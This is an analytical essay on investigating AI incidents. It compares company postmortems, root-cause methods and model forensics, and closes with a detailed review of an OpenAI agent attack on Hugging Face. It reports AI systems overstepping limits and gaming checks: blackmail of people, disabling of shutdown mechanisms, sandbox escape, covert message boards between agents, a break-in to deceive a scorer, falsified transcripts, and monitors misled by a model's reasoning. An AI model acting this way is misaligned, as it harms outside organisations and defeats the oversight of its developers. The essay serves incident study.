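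Another complaint is that reviews produce paperwork. In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Allspaw himself said most incident write-ups are "written to be filed, not to be read or learned from". Chris Evans, a co-founder of the software company incident.io, described "blameless buck-passing", in which people avoid naming anyone but still try to shift the implied fault to another team. He thinks the pressure to ensure an incident never recurs makes this worse.

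Practitioners disagree about whether reviews should focus on producing a list of fixes. In one industry survey, 91% of respondents considered collecting fixes to be the core purpose of their reviews. Honeycomb, a company with about 35 engineers, stopped tracking fixes because it would have made most of them anyway. Its reviews now concentrate on who knew what, when and how they knew it. This may suit a small team whose failures mainly delay its customers' data. It would be risky for an AI developer whose failures can harm outsiders, because outsiders can't tell whether an informal lesson has led to a change. Even when a review does list actions and assign owners, that is easier than making sure the actions are carried out.

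### When an AI model acted

The Friday Deploy describes postmortems that give "human error" as the root cause and a promise to take more care as the remedy. Blaming the model can end an inquiry just as early. The company may retrain the model or edit its instructions without asking why the agent had access to the server, who approved the test or why the alert showed only half an address. Blaming the model is also an easy way for the people at the review to avoid responsibility.

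A blameless review of a model's action can still try to find out why the action was likely under the circumstances, which include the model's training, its instructions and the tools it could use. The other half of the method, the promise not to punish, is meant to make people less afraid to speak. It has no obvious use for a model, which has no job to lose.

Reviewers also should not treat a model's explanation of its own behaviour as evidence of what caused it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat reported that when users asked about this, Grok replied that a "rogue employee" had changed its instructions without permission. But a chatbot can generate a plausible story from public posts, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to the company's investigation.

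Not blaming staff also leaves open whether the company is at fault, and a company's promise to its employees doesn't bind anybody else. Google's rule is to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. That is a sensible starting point for an interview with Dana. But if a company applies the rule to itself, it skips the question of why it didn't have better information, which a regulator or an injured customer would want answered. The company may have been negligent in how it staffed the monitoring team even if every engineer acted reasonably on the night.

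### Three companies explain themselves

Several AI companies have published their own accounts of failures. These may omit details found in internal accounts, partly because of legal advice, but they show how much a company is willing to admit about its decisions as well as its technology.

OpenAI's account is the most frank about a decision. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He compared the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good outage postmortem.

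In the technical part, OpenAI explains that it had combined several training changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and that it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the model because other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI now says that launching was "the wrong call".

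A review can find facts that test scores can't show, such as the testers' unease. OpenAI doesn't blame the testers for failing to identify the problem, and it promises to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good. But its account says "we decided" without explaining who made the decision or whether anyone was under pressure to release the update quickly, and the promised changes have no named owners or deadlines.

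Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. These quality failures were arguably too mild to count as an AI incident, but the document follows the postmortem form closely. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, until a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

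The explanation of the remaining fault is a good second story. Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem it was there for, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. Removing the workaround was reasonable given what the engineers believed, and an account limited to "an engineer removed a safeguard" would have left that out.

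Anthropic says less about judgement. It admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy rules, which restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, made the faults harder to investigate. Users began complaining in early August, but the company opened an investigation only late in the month because, it says, the first complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. It doesn't discuss who was assessing the complaints or what would have prompted an earlier investigation. The postmortem is still far more informative than the brief notices on Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025). The notice of 12 September reported that the company had found the root causes and deployed mitigations, while the postmortem, published five days later, explained why the faults had been so hard to find.

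xAI gave several explanations in 2025, and the earliest is the opposite of blameless. In February users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin didn't give a name, but colleagues could probably have guessed it.

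The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI's review process had also missed the change before a larger update went live. That matters more than where the employee used to work. It leaves open why one person could alter a public chatbot's instructions and what the reviewers were looking at. An employee who read Babuschkin's posts would have learned what could happen to anyone who made a similar mistake.

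xAI's statement on the South African episode in May, which VentureBeat reprinted, was more careful. It attributed the answers to an "unauthorized modification" and said that someone had circumvented the company's review process. It also promised three changes: public copies of Grok's instructions, extra checks on employees' edits, and a team to monitor answers around the clock. But it didn't identify who had made the change or explain how they got past the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. "Unauthorized" places the fault with whoever made the edit, and without the missing details nobody outside can judge whether the company's controls were adequate.

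In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI gave a much more technical explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update had brought outdated instructions back into use and that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One line told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to another factor, which is that the models behind chatbots initially train on unfiltered internet text.

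The July account doesn't blame anyone at xAI, but it also doesn't describe anyone making a decision. The long passages that Engadget quotes don't mention who wrote the instructions, who approved the update or what tests it passed. They also don't mention the monitoring team that xAI had promised in May, although the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

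## Finding causes when an AI system acted

xAI said it had found the faulty lines in Grok's instructions by running experiments. Most investigations start with something cheaper, usually a method that engineers or accident investigators developed long before AI agents existed. These older methods work well on the people, software and permissions around an agent. They are weaker on why the agent itself did what it did, and researchers have begun to study that by rerunning models under changed conditions.

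### Four older methods

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. An investigator asks why the event happened, asks why again about the answer, and stops after about five rounds, when she should have reached something the organisation can fix. For the bakery whose live account an AI agent deleted, it might go like this:

1. Why did the bakery lose two days of entries? The agent deleted its live account.
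2. Why did the agent delete it? It mistook the account for test data.
3. Why did it make that mistake? The bakery's name is Test Kitchen.
4. Why did the name matter? The database has no field that marks test accounts, so the agent had to go by names.
5. Why is there no such field? An engineer who knew every customer used to clear out the test accounts by hand.

The firm adds the field, and the exercise takes ten minutes. But another investigator might have answered the second question with "because its login allowed it to" and rewritten the permissions instead. The five whys follows a single chain of causes. The people answering the questions choose which chain, and their answers can't go beyond what they know. The third answer here is an unchecked guess about how a model reached its decision.

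A fault tree can represent several causes at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for an American missile programme. The investigator writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with "and" where the event needs all of them and with "or" where any one is enough. If an engineer had to approve the agent's list of deletions, the bakery would lose its account only if the agent picked a live account *and* the engineer missed it. If the agent picks a live account in 1 of 200 clean-ups and the engineer misses 1 mistake in 10, the firm should expect a wrongful deletion in 1 of 2,000 clean-ups.

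That multiplication assumes the two errors are independent, and they may not be. A name like Test Kitchen could fool the engineer too. If she misses half of the agent's mistakes, the rate rises to 1 in 400. Fault trees handle shared causes badly unless someone remembers to include them. Few firms also have reliable error rates for a recently installed agent.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation, sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation. This stops investigators from settling for "pilot error" and lets them compare many accidents. But the categories describe people, and sorting a cause doesn't explain it. For example, an investigator could put the bakery case under "inadequate supervision" without working out what the supervisor should have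 done.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for accidents in which no single part need have broken. Investigators first state what the system had to prevent. They then map everyone and everything that was supposed to keep it safe, along with the instructions and feedback that passed between them. For each control, they ask why it didn't prevent the event, and finally they look for weaknesses in the whole arrangement. For the bakery, they might find this:

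| Control | What should have happened | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | She lists the accounts to delete | The firm's guide told staff to give the agent requests in plain language |
| The agent's login | It has no power to delete live data | Someone copied an administrator's login for a trial, and nobody narrowed it afterwards |
| The agent's own checks | It looks for recent activity before deleting | It displayed last week's sales and went ahead; nobody knows why |
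| The warning a month earlier | The colleague who stopped the same mistake reports it | Nobody was in charge of the agent, so she had no one to tell |

The five whys traced the failure to a missing database field. CAST shows that the firm gave an agent the power to delete customers' data without making anyone responsible for how it used that power. Adding the field would not fix that problem, and the agent might delete invoices next time. But CAST requires many interviews and can produce a long list of findings without showing which matters most. It also leaves the third row of the table unfinished.

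### A framework for agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the human-factors approach to AI agents and divides the causes of their failures into three groups.

*System factors* stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include the data and feedback used in training, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). For example, a programming agent may fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages.

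*Contextual factors* are specific to the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. A customer-service agent may give generic advice only because a limit on database requests prevented it from retrieving the customer's order history.

*Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. "The agent mistook a live account for test data" describes a cognitive error, which a review using this framework must still explain. The account's misleading name and the agent's excessive permissions are contextual factors. If the agent couldn't see recent sales because the scaffolding cut off that part of the page, that is a system factor.

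The groups can overlap. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor in whichever group best helps identify a fix. This is sensible for one firm but could make reports from several firms harder to compare.

To find out which factors mattered, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, including what the user asked and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works)
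- system documentation, and access to the system itself
- information about the tools the agent used

At the bookkeeping firm, the logs could show whether the sales figures reached the model. The documentation could show whether its standing instructions required it to check for recent activity, and the tool information could show whether the delete command required confirmation. Ezell and colleagues would put some of this material in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as approvals, escalation routes and design changes made after launch. They also warn that the memory systems of current agents may not let investigators trace an incident.

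The framework generates hypotheses. Logs can rule some of them out, but several may fit the same transcript equally well.

### Mistake or misalignment?

Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. How the company should respond depends on why the model did it, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If the model was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need much more expensive protection.

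The post calls telling these cases apart "model forensics". It counts a harmful action as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent. Words such as "knew" are awkward here because a model may not have coherent, human-like motives. The post therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, which at least makes it testable.

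A harmful act is poor evidence of a harmful aim. One post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. It did this in 86% of trials when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%, which is still high. In another case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. These cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

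*Model Incrimination* examines six test environments in which models misbehave. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to come up with possible explanations, then change the prompt or the environment to test them. They cannot check their conclusion against the model's true motive, so they rely on separate experiments that support the same explanation.

In one case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check for a certain type of programming error and then save its work. The existing code was full of such errors, so the check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead. In its chain of thought, it often noted that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. Was it avoiding effort, had it misunderstood the task, or did it know that the developer would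 object?

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it should use the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| It thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | When asked about the same situation in the third person, it should sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| It knows the developer would object | When it can choose the scope of a review, it should more often pick a narrow one that misses the workaround | No sign of this |

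The first two results support the idea that the model was, in effect, lazy. The third is much weaker evidence that it wasn't hiding anything, because the model may have recognised the review as a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. The post reports real laziness and no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that its conclusion about misalignment could easily be wrong.

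An investigator could test the bakery case the same way, by renaming the account Corner Kitchen, leaving everything else alone and running the agent again. If the agent still deletes the account, the third answer in the five whys was wrong or at least incomplete.

She would have to run it many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent misbehaves in 13% of runs, 20 runs in a row will be clean about 6% of the time even if nothing has changed. Changing one condition at a time can also mislead her. If the account's name and its age would each be enough to make the agent delete it, removing only one of those clues would make no difference. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, addressed this problem by testing many combinations of 12 environmental factors on several models, then using statistics to estimate how much each factor affected unsanctioned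 behaviour.

*Why did my model do that*, an earlier forensics study, found that investigators can sometimes identify a single decisive factor behind a model's behaviour, but that this is much harder in more complex settings. In one case, the study traced a deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had made up. The other models in the study showed no such tendency.

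### Reruns after real incidents

Researchers can choose a manageable problem for a laboratory case, but Anthropic has also used similar methods on incidents it didn't plan. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

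Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as a sign that they believed it. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, that conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's chain of thought about 1% of the time.

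Anthropic then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and let the model continue from there. When the edits added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Its behaviour barely changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more.

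Two other changes had a larger effect. When the transcript explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model at once in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started. The weaker effect of the earlier reminder suggests that an instruction can lose much of its force within a few steps, which is more useful for designing safeguards than a verdict on the model's character.

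Anthropic also reran another incident, in which an unnamed research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In most of the reruns, the model continued. A transcript records only one of the things a model might have done, and a review based on this one alone would have overrated the model's judgement.

These experiments also have limits. Another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses, and each rerun began with the model's earlier misbehaviour still in the transcript, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But those answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators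 wouldn't read. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model in training for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, which would make later investigations harder.

### What a rerun needs

To rerun an incident, investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they stood at the time, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. They also need the same system prompt, tools and settings, including the one that controls how much the model's answers vary. Even then, the rerun may differ from the original because an outside website may have changed or disappeared. Investigators can ask another model to imitate the site, though this makes the rerun somewhat less realistic.

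Above all, an investigator needs the same model that was involved in the incident. DeepSeek R1's unusual motive shows why a similar model is not enough. The largest AI incident of 2026 shows how easily the original can become unavailable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. A company could avoid this conflict by keeping a copy that investigators can run in strict isolation.

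Reruns can show which conditions set off a behaviour, but not where the tendency came from. To find that, investigators may need the training data and earlier versions of the model. Anthropic searched its training records back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It did find examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, but these didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training didn't directly reward them. In a separate test, adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem, so this may be a remedy even though the cause isn't fully understood.

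METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover training. METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment, and prefers that outsiders lead them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### When there is too much to read

All of these methods start with reading the transcript. In the Hugging Face case, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters because they had interfered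 with the analysis.

METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, but it found the model's analysis poor in several ways. One instance of the model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

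The model also tended to accept the agents' view of events. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model's summary didn't make the deception clear. When METR asked another instance to check the summary, it replied that the summary might have made the agent look worse than it deserved, because other agents had approved the change.

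AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought may, in general, be prone to being misled by its reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the target was simulated. A monitor that sees only the model's actions can't be misled this way, but it also lacks evidence about motive. Investigators could use both kinds and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

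GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest. It had taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's largest dataset came from it. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had and was not confident of noticing if it did. The worry is partly that reading hundreds of transcripts in which agents cooperate against the rules might make a model more inclined to do the same, though there is no evidence that this happened. Few investigators would have a model involved in an incident sort the evidence if they had another choice.

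One option is to use another developer's model, which avoids asking a model to judge copies of itself. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its own analysis of the attack. Another developer's model can still make careless mistakes or accept false claims. A company may also not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it can avoid doing so by running a model with freely available weights on its own computers.

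People can also check a random sample. METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find each one's author in the transcripts. This showed that its dataset covered well over 95% of the relevant messages. Checking the model's interpretations was harder, because an excerpt often made little sense without a lot of context. Random samples also tend to miss rare events. If investigators read 100 of 1,300 transcripts and find that the AI reader made no mistakes, the reader could still have misjudged 3% of the full set, or nearly 40. If a single transcript holds the crucial evidence, a sample of 100 has a 1 in 13 chance of including it.

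Investigators can test more directly whether an AI reader catches rare events by adding transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many it finds. Known incidents can serve the same purpose. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test, and the new search could still miss an incident that looks different.

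Researchers can plant motives in models as well as misconduct. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked directly. Investigators can test their methods on these models because the researchers know what they planted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test closer to forensics, in which two models take the same harmful action, one deliberately and the other by mistake. In a rough version, an agent sends money to an email address that is one letter away from a friend's. One model has instructions to divert the payment, while the other has seen the wrong address throughout. A good investigation should find that only the first model diverted the money deliberately.

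## Four accounts of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident compared

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent should have worked alone in a sealed environment. Instead, without being told to, agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production server processes there and downloaded four private code repositories.

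Hugging Face published the first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) published its own on 21 July and updated it twice the next week. Hugging Face then published a technical postmortem, on 27 July according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR released the results of an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

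OpenAI also gave a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed there that the agents had been messaging one another. Some of the material in the August reports was therefore already public.

### The sequence of events

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The "package server" is a machine inside OpenAI that gave agents approved software without letting them onto the internet.

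| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to the package server, the first known case |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note on the server asking other agents for it |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes, and the server begins to work as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access |
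| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a security test whose agents are using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks the server out. Responders discover the administrator-level break-in and rebuild the server, which wipes the message board |
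| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
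| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

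The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### What each account added

| Account | What it added | Evidence behind it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, first notice | An AI agent had carried out the break-in, with more than 17,000 recorded actions | Its own logs | Whose agent it was, what it wanted, and whether customers' data was affected |
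| OpenAI, first notice | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a security test with reduced safeguards | An investigation a few days old, and contact with Hugging Face | The agents' messages to one another, the signs in May and June, and the 27 June alert |
| Hugging Face, postmortem | A reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days | Logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used, and contributions from OpenAI | Details of how the agents had escaped from OpenAI's environment |
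| OpenAI, technical report | The warnings before July, the advice not to stop the run, and how similar behaviour had grown during training | Security logs, transcripts and training records | Why staff reacted as they did, and how many agents took part |
| METR, investigation | The number of agents, a different account of their motive, and the falsified transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Training, safeguards and decisions by OpenAI's staff, all outside the agreed scope |

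The later accounts also qualify some earlier statements. In its July notice, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI did receive an alert, but only on 19 July, and the alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI had not noticed it.

OpenAI stated on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report doesn't contradict this, but adds that the agents that regained administrator access to OpenAI's own package server on 19 July were running on a model from the same family as Astra, then the company's next model. Readers could not have learned of this connection from the July statement. OpenAI stresses that the two models had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

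### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to notice the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June responders investigated an alert and correctly concluded that agents in a security test were using the package server to communicate and to reach other machines. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders investigating a different alert found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious break-in.

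The alert on 27 June resembles Dana's at 01:52, but Dana thought hers was a false alarm. The OpenAI responders knew that the activity was real and that agents were behind it, and the on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, and the right fix depends on the reason for it. The staff may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability, or that the environment would contain the agents. They may also have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run.

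Apparently, few people heard what the responders had learned. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed, and did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. So the company treated the break-in it discovered on 5 July mostly as an ordinary security problem. It removed shared credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and reported it to the server's manufacturer. These repairs were sensible, but they did not address the fact that the agents had learned to look for one another. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

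Acting on the May sighting might have prevented more than the July attack. OpenAI writes that the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model it had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. With an earlier response, that model might have had less practice using them. This is uncertain, because OpenAI found that similar habits were also developing elsewhere in training.

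OpenAI published two accounts of these missed chances on the same day. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post summarising the report, says they "should have". The post is more candid on that point, but its timeline goes straight from 26 June to 4 July. It omits the alert in between and does not mention that on-call staff had looked at the message board and let the run continue.

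### How many agents, and what they wanted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began in early July. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it.

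Hugging Face gave no motive in its first notice because it had no suspect. It wondered whether an attacker had tricked a commercial model into helping or had used one with freely available weights. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the agents were after solutions to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. In its postmortem, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also took the view that the agents were trying to steal the answers instead of solving the challenge.

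METR's account is different. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a secret string that proves it got into the target. Within four hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything, according to METR's summary. Many of them therefore already had the answers by the time of the attack. But some had read the research paper on the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR believes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

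The agents attacked another company to get past a check that was not active in OpenAI's version of the test, and their scores did not improve.

This changes what a developer should do. If agents are looking for answers, hiding the answers better is a reasonable remedy, but it helps much less with an agent that already has the answer, cannot complete the task honestly and keeps looking for a way to make its result look legitimate. Such an agent needs an acceptable way to report that the task is impossible. OpenAI's figures support this reading. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

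OpenAI's technical report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while its blog post agrees with METR that most of them already had the flag. This agreement lends the claim some support, though OpenAI had METR's findings when it wrote its account. OpenAI and METR also both rely heavily on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, and Anthropic's reruns exposed weaknesses in that kind of evidence.

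Many agents joined in, even though some had written that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. METR suggests they did so because they believed the board's research would be useful to everyone and because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but stopped, noting that its instructions covered only the test target. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Others refused and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

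### The falsified transcripts

METR found that the agents' transcripts were not fully reliable, which is a problem for anyone who investigates AI incidents. Agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command when the computer had run another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. One transcript shows an agent telling the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

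All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials like that one. They were apparently meant to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw little sign that agents were trying to mislead people. It also found no agent that had managed to rewrite its transcript after the event, though several tried. But the AI-run search that produced the figure missed at least one known case, so the real share is probably higher, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to spot.

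OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with this. It acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found false entries in dozens of the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that nobody altered the logs after they were written, which would fit METR's evidence, or it may be referring to a different set of logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask.

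An investigator who read only one of these reports would trust transcripts more or less depending on which one it was. For now, METR's version is safer to rely on because it describes specific records, unlike OpenAI's sentence.

### Why the later accounts contained more

The differences between the accounts are partly due to time. Hugging Face had already counted more than 17,000 actions when it published its first notice. Its postmortem 11 days later raised the total only slightly, but by then the company understood the actions better. It had sorted them into about 6,280 clusters and placed them in order, which showed that more than 40% of the agents' activity took place on 11 July. METR's investigators also needed time to understand what they saw. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only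 on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that handed out much of the work.

Hugging Face could have studied the agents' actions for months without finding out that they came from a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but did not know that Hugging Face had replaced the stolen credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's notice as the victim's view and OpenAI's as the part that the victim could not supply. For example, Hugging Face inferred the agents' motive from what they did on its systems, and the natural inference was that they wanted to steal answers. The evidence for the imagined scorer was in messages and written reasoning that only OpenAI held.

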